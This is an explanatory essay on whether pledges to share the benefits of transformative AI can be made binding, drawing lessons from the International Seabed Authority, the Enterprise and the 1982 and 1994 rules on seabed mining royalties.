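# Can pledges to share transformative AI benefits with all humanity be made binding? The evidence from seabed mining

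## What has been promised, and what would make a promise binding?

Benefit-sharing, a term common in natural resource law, means that those who exploit a resource pass on money, technology or access to those who do not. Since the 2010s the idea has also entered the debate on artificial intelligence, where researchers, companies and their owners have promised that the gains from the most powerful systems will reach everyone. Promises on that scale are rare. The one with the longest legal history concerns the metals of the deep ocean floor, which a 1982 United Nations treaty reserved for the benefit of all humanity.

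The promise to share AI's benefits has taken several forms. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which holds that people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human mind) only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. The principle is reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading guide to the book. In 2018 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, published a charter committing it to use any influence it gained over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of all. On 18 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if its stockholders approved. A day later Elon Musk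 pledged one share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to "every kid in America". *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (Chapman, 2026) values the gift at about $10.66 billion.

The pledges of 2026 are more concrete than the earlier statements, but also narrower. Musk named American children as the recipients, and Anthropic spoke of possible donations to nonprofits or payments to "specific populations". Divided among everyone in the world, Musk's gift would be worth a little over a dollar each, which suggests that profits would have to be very large before sharing them with everyone made much difference.

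That is why proposals for sharing usually concern exceptional profits from exceptional technology. Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so it covers superintelligence, AGI and any less capable system that changed the world as much. An AI windfall is a profit so large that a company could earn it only through a fundamental advance in AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are the most likely to earn one.

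### The commitment problem

A promise to share a windfall costs a company much less before anyone knows who will win than after that company has won. Suppose that a hundred companies each have one chance in a hundred of earning a windfall of $1 trillion, and that each promises to give away a fifth of it. When they sign, the promise has an expected cost of $2 billion for each company, or less if the windfall is decades away, and it earns them goodwill at once. After the race, one company owes $200 billion and the other ninety-nine owe nothing. The winner then has a strong reason to escape the promise and plenty of money to spend on doing so. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later.

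*Superintelligence 28* summarises Bostrom's case for starting collaboration early, while the parties do not yet know who will gain. Few people at that stage think the matter important enough to negotiate about, so he suggested beginning with a general principle. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, presents the same reasoning. One supporter of the principle hoped to spread the expectation of sharing "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

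This explains why a company might sign early. It is less clear why the same company would pay later, when it no longer has the ignorance that made signing easy. Public expectation may help, because a winner that broke a famous promise could lose staff and customers, and might provoke a government into taking the money anyway. But those losses may look tolerable next to $200 billion. Early promises also tend to be vague, because people who do not know what they will be sharing find it hard to say how much of it to share. The winner can later choose the interpretation that costs least. Bostrom accepted that his own wording was vague and would eventually need specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

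### Five tests of a binding promise

A promise is binding when someone other than the promiser can enforce it and the promiser cannot change it alone. Its value also depends on what is promised. Five questions help assess both: who owes, what triggers payment, how the amount is set, who can enforce the promise, and who can change it.

It matters who makes the promise. When three flatmates sign a lease jointly, the landlord can usually claim the whole rent from any one of them, but a friend who moves in later without signing owes the landlord nothing. With companies, the one that makes the promise may not be the one that earns the money, for instance if a parent company makes the pledge and a subsidiary in another country earns the profits.

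A car warranty shows how a trigger works. The maker pays for a repair if a part fails within, say, three years or 60,000 miles, but not if the owner wore it out, and disputes tend to be about which of these happened. "When AGI arrives" would be a poor trigger, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI. Annual profits above a stated sum would be a better one, though accountants can move some profits between years and companies.

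Negotiators over seabed mining had to choose whether to base the amount owed on sales or on profit, much as an author and a publisher do. An author who receives 10% of the cover price can check the payment against the number of copies sold. A share of the publisher's net profit may look more generous, but the publisher decides which costs to subtract first, and there may be no profit left to share.

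A promise is harder to enforce when the person who benefits is not the person who signed. Life insurance deals with this by naming a beneficiary, so a widow can claim the money from the insurer even though she never signed her husband's policy. Humanity cannot bring a claim itself, so some person or institution has to hold the right on its behalf, with the money to go to court and a reason to do so.

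A bank's customer can rely on the interest rate in a contract only if the bank cannot change it. A bank that has lent at a fixed rate for ten years cannot raise the rate in the third year, whatever happens in the market. On an ordinary savings account, it can usually cut the rate by giving notice.

Musk's pledge specifies an amount, one share per child, and a trigger date, next year. But Chapman reported no further details of how Musk would carry it out, so it is unclear even whether he or SpaceX would supply the shares. American courts do not generally enforce a bare promise of a gift, so Musk can probably change the plan as he likes until the shares change hands. Anthropic's pledge also includes a definite number, but the company proposes to keep the fund as a wholly owned subsidiary and let its board decide on later increases. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs,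 AI companies are sketching plans*, quoted the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who thought the announcement reflected an intention to act in the future more than an act now. They also found that the AI companies had not yet decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

### Kinds of obligation

The answers to the last two questions, about enforcement and change, depend heavily on what kind of obligation the promiser has taken on.

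A moral obligation depends on conscience and reputation. Bostrom's principle is one, and so is the pledge by Anthropic's founders to donate 80% of their wealth, as ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* (2026) lists "universal prosperity" among the company's principles and explains that OpenAI wants a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. Nobody could enforce that statement in court, and OpenAI can change it at any time. But employees and journalists can use such statements to judge a company's conduct, and legislators sometimes borrow the wording. Bostrom imagined his own principle beginning as a voluntary commitment and later becoming part of law and treaty.

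A contractual obligation arises when parties exchange promises that a court will enforce. Neither side can withdraw alone, but they can usually agree to change the terms, and outsiders have no claim unless the contract gives them one. A contract for the benefit of humanity would therefore need a counterparty, perhaps a charity or a trust, that would insist on payment even when payment became painful. The Windfall Clause is a proposed contractual obligation under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away a rising share of extremely large profits.

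A company's obligations are set out in its founding documents and ownership structure. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged OpenAI to define "benefiting humanity" in its articles of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state, arguing that commitments placed there are public and durable. It also looked to the attorneys general of Delaware and California to keep OpenAI's charitable mission enforceable. However, shareholders can normally vote to amend the articles, and a member of the public who feels cheated of a benefit usually has no right to sue.

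A statutory obligation does not need the company's consent. A legislature imposes a tax, for example, and officials collect it. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe as holding a stake in AI-driven growth and paying the returns directly to people. If a government ran the fund, it would presumably need a statute. For a promise to all humanity, the weakness is that a parliament answers to its own voters, who may see little reason to send the proceeds abroad. A later parliament can also repeal the law.

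Treaty obligations bind states to one another. They are the only kind that can be owed to nearly all of humanity, represented by its governments. No single member can rewrite the text. But a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it, and most treaties allow members to leave. Companies are not parties to treaties, so states have to pass the duty on to them through national law or contracts. The law of seabed mining does both. A mining company signs a contract with an international body, and a member state that backs the company's application has to supervise it.

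### Nodules and the common heritage of mankind

Manganese nodules are dark lumps of metal oxide, often about the size of a potato, that lie on the ocean floor, mostly at depths of 4,000 to 6,000 metres. They grow by a few millimetres in a million years. Scientists aboard the British ship HMS *Challenger* dredged up samples in the 1870s, but the nodules remained a curiosity for most of the next century. The commercial interest is in their metals. Manganese, which is used to make steel, makes up roughly a quarter or more of the dry weight in the better deposits. Nickel and copper make up roughly 1% each, and cobalt less. The best-known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, lies in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. *The benefit sharing regime of the International Seabed Authority* (Thiele, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists two other kinds of deposit that the mining rules now under negotiation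 would cover, massive sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, but the early hopes were for nodules.

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, described these hopes to a committee of the General Assembly. Relying on estimates by the American engineer John Mero, he said the nodules of the Pacific held enough copper to last 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land, and enough nickel to last 150,000 years, compared with 100 years on land.

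Pardo feared that the states with the best technology would take the seabed, and the law of the time made this plausible. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, and deeper wherever exploitation was possible, so a state's claim could grow as its technology improved. He proposed a treaty and an international agency that would hold the deep seabed as a trustee for all countries. He thought the agency might take in about $6 billion a year by 1975, most of it for the development of poor countries. That forecast also included revenue from offshore oil and gas, much of which coastal states later secured for themselves.

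The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on 17 December 1970, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. The declaration described the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, as the common heritage of mankind. No state or person was to appropriate any part of it, and exploitation was to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries. Such a declaration has political weight but does not oblige a state to pay anybody. The Assembly left the working rules to a future treaty.

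Twelve years later, Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention) turned the declaration's central idea into law for the Area, the ocean floor beyond the jurisdiction of any state. No state may claim the Area's minerals, and all rights in them belong to mankind as a whole. In Article 311 the parties also agreed never to amend the basic principle of common heritage. They gave no such protection to the payments or the voting rules, and the industrial states got terms of that kind rewritten in the 1994 Agreement, before the Convention came into force.

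### The Authority and the duty to share

The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, acts for mankind in the Area. It had 167 member states, plus the European Union, when it published *Equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits from deep-sea mining* (2022). Each member has one vote in the Assembly, which gives final approval to the rules for sharing money. The Council has 36 members, some elected because they are large consumers of the metals found on the seabed, leading investors in seabed mining, or exporters of the same metals from mines on land. It approves mining contracts and adopts the regulations that miners must follow. Two expert bodies prepare most of the decisions. The Legal and Technical Commission reviews mining applications and advises the Council on them, and the Finance Committee drafts the financial rules, including those for sharing money.

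Article 140 requires activities in the Area to benefit mankind as a whole, regardless of where states are located, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who do not yet govern themselves. It also requires the Authority to provide for the equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits, without discrimination.

The article sets no percentage or date, but the International Seabed Authority explains the order in which income from mining would be used. It would first cover the Authority's own running costs, which member states now pay through annual contributions. Part of it would then go into a fund for developing countries whose exports suffer from seabed competition. Only the remainder would be available for sharing among the members. Because the members count as humanity's representatives, in law a payment to a government counts as a payment towards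 its people's share.

Even the word "equitable" can be read in more than one way. The International Seabed Authority finds two rationales in Article 140. One is that mankind owns the minerals in common, so every owner has a claim, and the other is to redistribute income, so poorer states should receive more. The Authority also gives equal weight to non-monetary benefits, and counts a legal regime that prevents unrestrained exploitation as a benefit to humanity in itself. On that view, it can deliver benefits before it has received any royalties. Thiele and colleagues, writing for the German Environment Agency, apply a stricter test. They want to subtract the damage that mining does to deep-sea ecosystems before counting any benefit, and they expect the gain to the common heritage to be small under the payment system the Authority has been discussing.

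Article 140 is firmer than any of the AI pledges on two of the five tests, enforcement and change. Member states can bring disputes before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, and no member can strike the article out. The article is weak on the amount. The chamber may not substitute its own discretion for the Authority's, so a state that thought its share too small probably could not ask the judges to set a larger one.

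| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Pardo proposes an international regime for the deep seabed |
| 1970 | The General Assembly declares the seabed the common heritage of mankind |
| 1973 | Treaty negotiations open at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea |
| 1982 | The conference adopts the Convention by 130 votes to 4; the United States votes against |
| 1994 | States adopt the 1994 Agreement in July; the Convention comes into force in November and the Authority begins its existence |
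| 2001 | The Authority signs its first exploration contracts |
| 2021 | Nauru, a Pacific island state, starts a two-year clock for the Authority to finish its mining rules |
| 2023 | The two years run out and the rules remain unfinished |
| 2025 | President Trump orders faster permits for seabed mining under American law; The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applies through its American subsidiary |
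| 2026 | The Authority has still received no royalty from mining |

This history is useful for thinking about AI because the two cases are alike in three fairly specific ways. First, the promise was made to all of humanity, including people in landlocked countries with no ships and no mining industry. Second, only a handful of companies, nearly all from industrial states, had any prospect of lifting nodules from several kilometres down, so those who would have to pay were few, capable and well connected at home. Third, nobody knew what the resource was worth. Delegates who had heard Pardo's figures were bargaining over the proceeds of an industry that did not exist, with estimates that ranged from enormous wealth to nothing, and they had to write down who would mine, who would pay and how much.

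## Could humanity own a mining company of its own?

Under the Convention, states and companies could apply to the Authority for mining contracts, and humanity would also mine on its own account through the Enterprise, a company that the Authority would own and run. The Enterprise would collect nodules, ship them ashore, extract the metals and sell them. This "parallel system" was a compromise between developing countries, many of which wanted the Authority to do all the mining, and industrial states, which wanted access for their own companies.

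### The 1982 design

The Enterprise was to get its mineral deposits from its competitors. Under Article 8 of the Convention's Annex III, an applicant for a contract had to propose an area large and rich enough for two mines. The applicant divided the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gave the Authority its survey data on both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose one part, or 90 if it wanted an independent expert to check the data. That part became a reserved area, open only to the Enterprise and developing states, and the applicant received a contract for the other.

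Parents use the same method when one child cuts the cake and the other picks a slice. An applicant that drew the line unfairly risked losing the better half. The method works less well if the applicant knows more than its data show, for instance because it has sampled one half more thoroughly. But the arrangement, which lawyers call site banking, spared the Enterprise the cost of prospecting, which could run to tens of millions of dollars.

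The United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* required member states to provide enough money for one complete mine, including transport, processing and marketing. Half would come as long-term, interest-free loans from the members, in proportion to their United Nations dues. The Enterprise would borrow the other half commercially, and the members would guarantee the debt. If the whole project cost $1 billion, a state that paid a quarter of the United Nations budget, as the United States then did, would lend $125 million and guarantee another $125 million. At an interest rate of 10%, a promise to repay $125 million after twenty years is worth only about $19 million when the loan is made, so the loan would be mostly a gift. The Enterprise would also repay its commercial lenders before the members.

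Members had to commit money without waiting to see whether the venture looked sound. Each had to deposit irrevocable promissory notes within 60 days of the Convention's entry into force, or within 30 days of joining if that was later. The Enterprise would cash the notes as it needed the money. But a state that stayed out of the Convention lent nothing, so a quarter of the capital might be missing if the United States did not join. Members could agree on how to cover a shortfall only by consensus, which meant that any one of them could block a plan.

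Equipment was a harder problem because nobody sold a complete system for lifting nodules from 5,000 metres down. Article 5 of Annex III therefore made technology transfer a condition of every mining contract. If the Enterprise could not buy equally good technology on the open market on fair terms, it could require a contractor to sell it the technology the contractor was using, at a fair commercial price. The sale would include designs, manuals, training and the legal right to use them. The contractor could use an outside supplier's equipment only if the supplier promised in writing to sell to the Enterprise too. Developing states applying to mine a reserved area could invoke the same duty.

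For a contractor, this meant equipping a competitor that had cheaper capital and lighter obligations. For up to ten years after commercial production began, while the Enterprise became self-supporting, the Assembly was to exempt it from payments to the Authority and leave all its net income in its reserves. After that, any income the Assembly did not keep in reserve would go to the Authority. Even if everything had gone to plan, humanity might have waited a decade after production began to receive any money.

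### The company after 1994

The industrial states obtained the 1994 Agreement as a condition of joining. It kept the Enterprise in name but removed most of what would have allowed it to start work. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) reproduces the new terms.

| | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A 15-member board and a director-general | The Authority's Secretariat performs the functions until the Enterprise can operate independently |
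| First mines | Alone or with partners | Joint ventures only |
| Capital | Members fund one mine through loans and guarantees | Members have no duty to fund any mine |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it on request | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it through a joint venture |
| Obligations | Special treatment, including a payment holiday | The obligations that apply to other contractors |
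| Reserved areas | For the Enterprise and developing states | The same, but the contractor that gave up the area has first refusal on a joint venture there |

A weaker duty to help the Enterprise obtain technology survived. If the Enterprise cannot get the technology it needs, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help it buy on commercial terms, with protection for intellectual property. Member states promise to cooperate "fully and effectively". A company's failure to cooperate fully is much harder to show than its refusal to sell a machine.

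It is less clear whether the Enterprise still has its temporary exemption from payments. The 1994 Agreement applies contractors' obligations to the Enterprise and prevails over the old statute where the two conflict, but it does not expressly cancel the exemption. As late as February 2026, the head of the Enterprise gave African officials a lecture on the "unique financial benefits" in its statute. Delegates are still arguing over whether "contractor" in the draft mining rules should include the Enterprise.

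The Enterprise's independence now depends on others' decisions. The Council must consider it after receiving an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise or approving another operator's mining contract. If joint ventures with the Enterprise accord with "sound commercial principles", the Council must direct it to operate independently, but neither the Convention nor the 1994 Agreement defines that phrase. In practice, an office inside the Secretariat has to negotiate a deal good enough to justify turning that office into a company.

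### Two offers and a staff of two

In 2012 Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company that hoped to mine sulphides off Papua New Guinea, made the first proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise, to develop eight reserved blocks in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The Council discussed the offer in July 2013 and concluded that it was too early for the Enterprise to operate independently. Going further would have been awkward because the Enterprise had no staff to judge the terms, so the Secretariat would have been negotiating with a company while serving the body that had to regulate it. Nautilus ran out of money and collapsed in 2019.

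The next potential partner was Poland, which told the Authority in 2018 that it was interested in a joint venture. It had just obtained a contract to explore for sulphides on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. A government was a more reassuring partner than a small mining company, but the talks did not lead to a joint venture. This failure is harder to attribute to a single cause. The Authority had not finished its mining rules, so neither side could work out what a joint mine would have to pay, and the Enterprise still had no capital to contribute.

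A special representative of the International Seabed Authority's Secretary-General looked after the Enterprise from 2020 to 2023, according to the Authority's announcement of the next appointment. The Council then agreed to fill the post of interim director-general, which the 1994 Agreement had provided for, and Eden Charles, a diplomat from Trinidad and Tobago, took the post. He reports administratively to the Secretary-General but is accountable to the Council and the Assembly.

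By May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of Charles and one research assistant, as he wrote in the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). They followed metal markets, commented on the draft mining rules and looked for partners. In September 2025 Charles presented a draft joint-venture agreement to contractors in Goa. In such a deal, the partner would provide the capital and technology, and the Enterprise would provide the reserved areas. Charles described talks with one unnamed entity as very encouraging, but some possible partners told him they were reluctant to proceed without mining rules.

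Some member states were also in no hurry. When the Council discussed the report in July, many delegations praised Charles's work. But France thought some of the preparations were premature, and Russia and India pointed out that nobody had defined sound commercial principles, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Council took note of the report without committing to any action.

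### Who holds the reserved areas?

The reserved areas are now the Enterprise's only substantial asset, and other miners have taken up a large part of them. Article 9 of Annex III allows a developing state, or a company that it sponsors and effectively controls, to apply for a reserved area that the Enterprise does not intend to use. Seven contractors have obtained exploration contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone this way.

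| Contractor | Sponsoring state | Contract | Owner or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru Ocean Resources | Nauru | 2011 | The Metals Company, Canada |
| Tonga Offshore Mining | Tonga | 2012 | Nautilus, later The Metals Company |
| Marawa Research and Exploration | Kiribati | 2015 | Kiribati, formerly in partnership with The Metals Company |
| Ocean Mineral Singapore | Singapore | 2015 | Keppel of Singapore, with a British minority partner |
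| Cook Islands Investment Corporation | Cook Islands | 2016 | The Cook Islands government, working with GSR of Belgium |
| China Minmetals | China | 2017 | The Chinese state |
| Blue Minerals Jamaica | Jamaica | 2021 | A Swiss parent company |

The companies from Nauru and Tonga first applied in 2008. Both governments hesitated because a serious accident at sea could bankrupt a small island state. Nauru proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber what a sponsor would owe, and in 2011 the chamber advised that a sponsoring state is not automatically liable for damage its contractor causes. The state must pass suitable laws and supervise the company with due diligence. This made sponsorship affordable for a government with very little money, though supervising a mine thousands of metres under the sea may still cost more than it can pay.

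Whether a foreign company can qualify by opening an office in Nauru then depends on the meaning of "effectively controls". It cannot if the words refer to ownership, but it can if they refer to regulation, provided that Nauru registers and supervises it. The Authority has generally accepted the regulatory reading. Delegates discussed the subject again in July 2026, when the Netherlands wanted a standard on effective control in place before the Council considers any application to mine.

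In two cases, the company that had given up half a site returned to that half as a partner. UK Seabed Resources, then owned by the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, contributed the area that Ocean Mineral Singapore now explores, and held a minority stake in the Singaporean company. GSR contributed the area that it explores with the Cook Islands. The small state may gain training, fees and a share of any profit, so this isn't necessarily a bad bargain for it. But other developing countries gain nothing directly, and the Enterprise loses a site.

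The Enterprise can object to such an application. Under the Authority's exploration rules, it has six months to decide whether it wants an area, and it can delay applicants further by giving notice that it is discussing a joint venture. On 8 September 2025 the Secretary-General received notice of an application for reserved areas from Impossible Metals Bahrain, an affiliate of an American robotics start-up. Charles's notice that the Enterprise had no objection is dated the next day. The rules provide for no payment to the Enterprise when it does not object, and with two employees and no capital it could hardly have claimed to need the site for its own use. The application was still before the Legal and Technical Commission in May 2026.

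The Enterprise also faces a threat from outside the treaty. Applications to mine without the Authority's permission overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, an area roughly the size of the Czech Republic. Charles warned that this could prevent the Enterprise from ever mining. The African Group, Russia and China were among those that shared his concern in July.

For sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the Authority gave applicants an alternative to surrendering a site. They can offer the Enterprise at least 20% of the shares in a joint venture, half of them free. The other half pays no profits until the applicant has recovered its investment. The applicant must also offer the Enterprise the option to buy up to 30% more. Most applicants for sulphide contracts have chosen to offer shares. The offer costs them nothing until there is a mine, but it would let humanity own part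 of the mine without having to raise the money for it.

### Was public ownership a good idea?

The best argument for the Enterprise is that an owner gains most from unexpected success. A mine that sells $1 billion of metal a year and costs $900 million to run earns its owner $100 million. If metal prices rise by a third, the owner earns about $433 million, while a 5% royalty on sales rises only from $50 million to $67 million. Pardo forecast this kind of success. But if prices fall by a fifth, the owner loses $100 million, while the royalty still brings in $40 million.

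By owning a mining company, the Authority would also learn what mining really costs. A contractor negotiating its payments has an incentive to overstate its costs and understate its prospects, and an official who has never run a mine can't easily contradict it. Norway has used public ownership of offshore oil for this purpose. The state holds direct stakes in many fields, pays its share of the costs and takes the same share of the income, so it sees the accounts as a partner as well as a tax collector. The Enterprise might also have trained engineers from countries with no seabed mining industry and given those countries a say in how the industry developed.

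Critics doubted that an international body could do any of this well. It had no experience of mining, and its directors would owe their seats to an Assembly of governments, even though the statute required them to ignore political considerations. A stake in a mine can also be expensive. Papua New Guinea paid about $120 million for 15% of Nautilus's first mine and lost the money when the company failed. That was a serious loss for a poor country, and it is a reason not to make poor countries guarantee a mine that nobody has yet shown to be profitable.

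The Authority would also have been both regulator and competitor. It would have judged its own company's applications alongside those of rivals, whose survey data it already held. A body that earns money from mining may find it harder to refuse permission when the environmental damage looks too great. The drafters tried to address this conflict of interest by giving the Enterprise its own board, accounts and legal liability. But the 1994 arrangement made the conflict worse by putting the Enterprise inside the Secretariat to save money. In July 2026, Ghana insisted that the company's operations must remain independent of the Secretariat.

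The lack of capital seems to me a different kind of objection, because it resulted from a choice. In 1982 the members had agreed on a way to fund the Enterprise, and the 1994 Agreement abolished it before the Enterprise could cash any promissory notes. So we can learn little from its history about whether a funded public company would have failed. Private companies have not opened a commercial mine in the Area either.

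### What an AI equivalent would need

The AI pledges described so far would give people money or shares. On the model of the Enterprise, humanity could instead own a developer and earn part of an AI windfall itself. Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, discussed a related idea, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" in which governments and companies would jointly develop or acquire advanced systems and widen access to them. Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Its member states have funded it since the 1950s, which shows that governments can run an expensive laboratory together. But CERN has no commercial rivals, and it can still study the same particles if an accelerator is two years late.

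The 1982 plan provided money for one mine, after which the Enterprise was supposed to support itself. An international AI laboratory, by contrast, would need new chips every few years to keep up with frontier developers, and it might have no income to pay for them. Promissory notes deposited at the start would protect the laboratory from governments that lost interest, but only until the first fund ran out.

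Technology transfer would be physically easy, since a trained model is a file that can be copied in hours. But a copied model, unlike a nodule collector, might help a criminal attack computer networks, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft. A model obtained through a forced sale would also go out of date quickly unless the developer had to hand over each new model, along with the people who knew how to improve it. Companies resisted selling mining equipment to a competitor, and I doubt they would have resisted this any less.

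The Enterprise's statute made its property immune from confiscation and from discriminatory restrictions "of any nature". An AI laboratory would also need this protection, because its host government could seize its data centre or a supplier state could block its chips. The few states able to do either would have to agree to grant it.

A guaranteed allotment of computing power would be cheaper, and is the nearest equivalent to a reserved area. A company building a cluster of 100,000 chips might have to set aside 5% of its computing time for an international body. The company could not keep the better share for itself, because an hour on one chip is worth about as much as an hour on another. But unused computing time is lost, whereas nodules keep their value on the seabed. A body with no researchers of its own would soon be in Charles's position, holding something valuable that it could not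 use. It would do better to auction its spare hours than to give them up for nothing, as the Enterprise does with its sites.

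## How much were the miners to pay?

The Enterprise has no capital, so at least at first, any income for humanity from the Area will have to come from other miners' payments. The negotiators of 1982 wrote those payments, including the percentages, into Article 13 of Annex III to the Convention. The 1994 Agreement cancelled most of the article before any miner had paid under it. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) reprints the cancelled paragraphs in italics, after the rules that replaced them.

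### The 1982 formula

An applicant for a contract would pay $500,000 towards the cost of processing its application, and the Authority would refund whatever it did not spend. From the day the contract came into force, the contractor would owe a fixed fee of $1 million a year. Once commercial production began, it would owe the greater of that fee and a "production charge". The production charge was an ad valorem royalty, a percentage of the market value of the metals, owed whether or not the contractor made a profit.

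Within a year of starting production, the contractor had to choose how to pay. It could pay the production charge alone, at 5% for the first ten years and 12% after that. Or it could pay a lower charge, 2% at first and 4% later, plus a share of its profit. The profit share rose with the contractor's return on investment for the year.

| Part of the year's profit that represents a return of | Authority's share, first period | Authority's share, second period |
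|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 20% or more | 50% | 70% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax, so a higher rate applies only to the part of the profit that falls in the higher bracket. The first period lasts until the contractor has recovered everything it spent developing the mine, plus 10% annual interest. This protects a contractor that takes longer than expected to break even, because the higher rates of the next period also start later.

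"Profit" here is based on the contractor's net proceeds, which are its revenue minus its operating costs (including the production charge) and, in each of the first ten years, a tenth of its initial development costs. The contractor may not deduct corporate income tax. A company that also ships and refines the nodules earns part of its net proceeds on land, where the Authority has no claim, so the formula counts only the "attributable" part, in proportion to mining's share of all the development costs. The return on investment is the attributable net proceeds divided by the development costs of mining.

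### A mine with $1 billion of sales

Suppose a mine yields metal worth $1 billion a year, its attributable net proceeds are $200 million, and the mining side cost $1.5 billion to develop. In year 5, a contractor that had chosen to pay only the production charge would owe 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million.

Under the mixed option, the contractor would owe a production charge of 2%, or $20 million, plus the profit share. The first-period rates apply because, at these figures, the contractor would still be recovering its investment. Its return on investment is $200 million divided by $1.5 billion, or 13.3%. A 10% return would be $150 million, so the Authority takes 35% of the first $150 million ($52.5 million) and 42.5% of the remaining $50 million ($21.25 million). With the production charge, the total is $93.75 million.

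In year 15 the production charge alone would be 12%, or $120 million, even if the mine had become no more profitable. It probably would be more profitable on paper, because the yearly deduction of $150 million for the original mining investment stops after year 10. With the same sales and running costs, the attributable net proceeds would rise to nearly $350 million. A contractor on the mixed option that had recovered its investment would then owe about $200 million.

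The options differ most when metal prices change. The next table shows the payments in year 5 at different prices, assuming that mining accounts for half of the development costs and that running costs, apart from the production charge, stay the same.

| Change in metal prices | Production charge alone | Lower charge plus profit share |
|---|---|---|
| Down 40% | $30 million | $13 million |
| Down 20% | $40 million | $52 million |
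| None | $50 million | $94 million |
| Up 20% | $60 million | $139 million |
| Up 40% | $70 million | $192 million |

If prices rise by 40%, the production charge also rises by 40%, but the mixed payment doubles. If prices fall by 40%, the mine earns almost nothing, and a contractor on the mixed option pays less than half as much as one on the production charge alone.

However, the contractor chose between the two options. With sales of $1 billion in year 5, the mixed option is cheaper only if attributable net proceeds are below about $86 million, a return of less than 6%. A contractor that expected to do well would choose the production charge alone and would never pay the top profit-share rate of 70%. The charge's later increase to 12% made this choice less attractive, but in the example it would still save the contractor about $80 million in year 15. The profit share was therefore likely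 to capture only windfalls that the contractor had not foreseen when it chose. The production charge alone also suited Soviet state enterprises, which did not calculate profit as Western companies did.

### How opponents agreed on a schedule

Governments' opening positions left little room for a deal. In its list of the issues at the 1977 and 1978 sessions, the GAO, the audit office of the American Congress, said the United States wanted financial terms that would not burden prospective miners. It thought the talks stood "little chance of success" without assured access on reasonable conditions. India, speaking for many developing countries, wanted a large fee in advance. In their handbook *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury put the fee at $60 million per site, payable about five years before the mine earned anything.

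A sum paid that early costs much more than it seems to. An investor who needs a return of 15% a year must earn about $121 million in year 5 to make up for $60 million spent at the start. Delegates could see this in a computer model that J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built to estimate the costs and returns of a seabed mine. A user entered the price of metals, the cost of ships and plant, and a proposed set of payments, and the model calculated the investor's return. LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the handbook, says that India and the United States compromised after reviewing the model. India learned that its early fee could stop mining altogether, and the Americans learned that a mine could afford to pay something.

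James Sebenius, who had worked for the American delegation, studied the model's part in the talks. In *The computer as mediator* (1982), he writes that such models can help when they seem independent and credible, because a negotiator can then abandon a position without appearing to concede to an opponent. It was hard for the MIT model to meet this condition because American government money had paid for the work, but it helped that the results embarrassed both sides.

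But the model could not predict the price of nickel in 1995. The developing countries tended to expect large profits, and the companies said they expected small ones. In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, Sebenius argues that this disagreement made a deal possible. Bräuninger and König (2000), in *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, summarise his analysis as resting on differences in how states judged probabilities, how much they feared risk and how they weighed early money against later money.

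Suppose that only the costs of the mine above are in doubt. If costs are high, attributable net proceeds are $75 million and the Authority receives about $46 million a year under the mixed option. If costs are low, proceeds are $450 million and the Authority receives about $211 million a year. A delegate who puts the chance of low costs at 80% expects the Authority to receive $178 million a year on average, while a company that puts it at 20% expects to pay $79 million. Both can sign the same schedule and believe they have done well, whereas with a fixed sum they would both expect the same payment.

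The formula also took account of other differences between the companies and the Authority. Companies with loans to repay cared most about the early years, so the rates were lower until a company had recovered its investment. The Authority, which needed some income in bad years, got a production charge that did not depend on profit.

A contingent schedule does not remove the commitment problem, because the companies would still want new terms if costs turned out low. Sebenius also warned that models may be irrelevant where basic values clash, and titled the part of his book on the financial talks "Agreement in the small, disagreement in the large". American negotiators had helped to design the formula, but the United States voted against the whole Convention in 1982.

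### Principles in place of percentages

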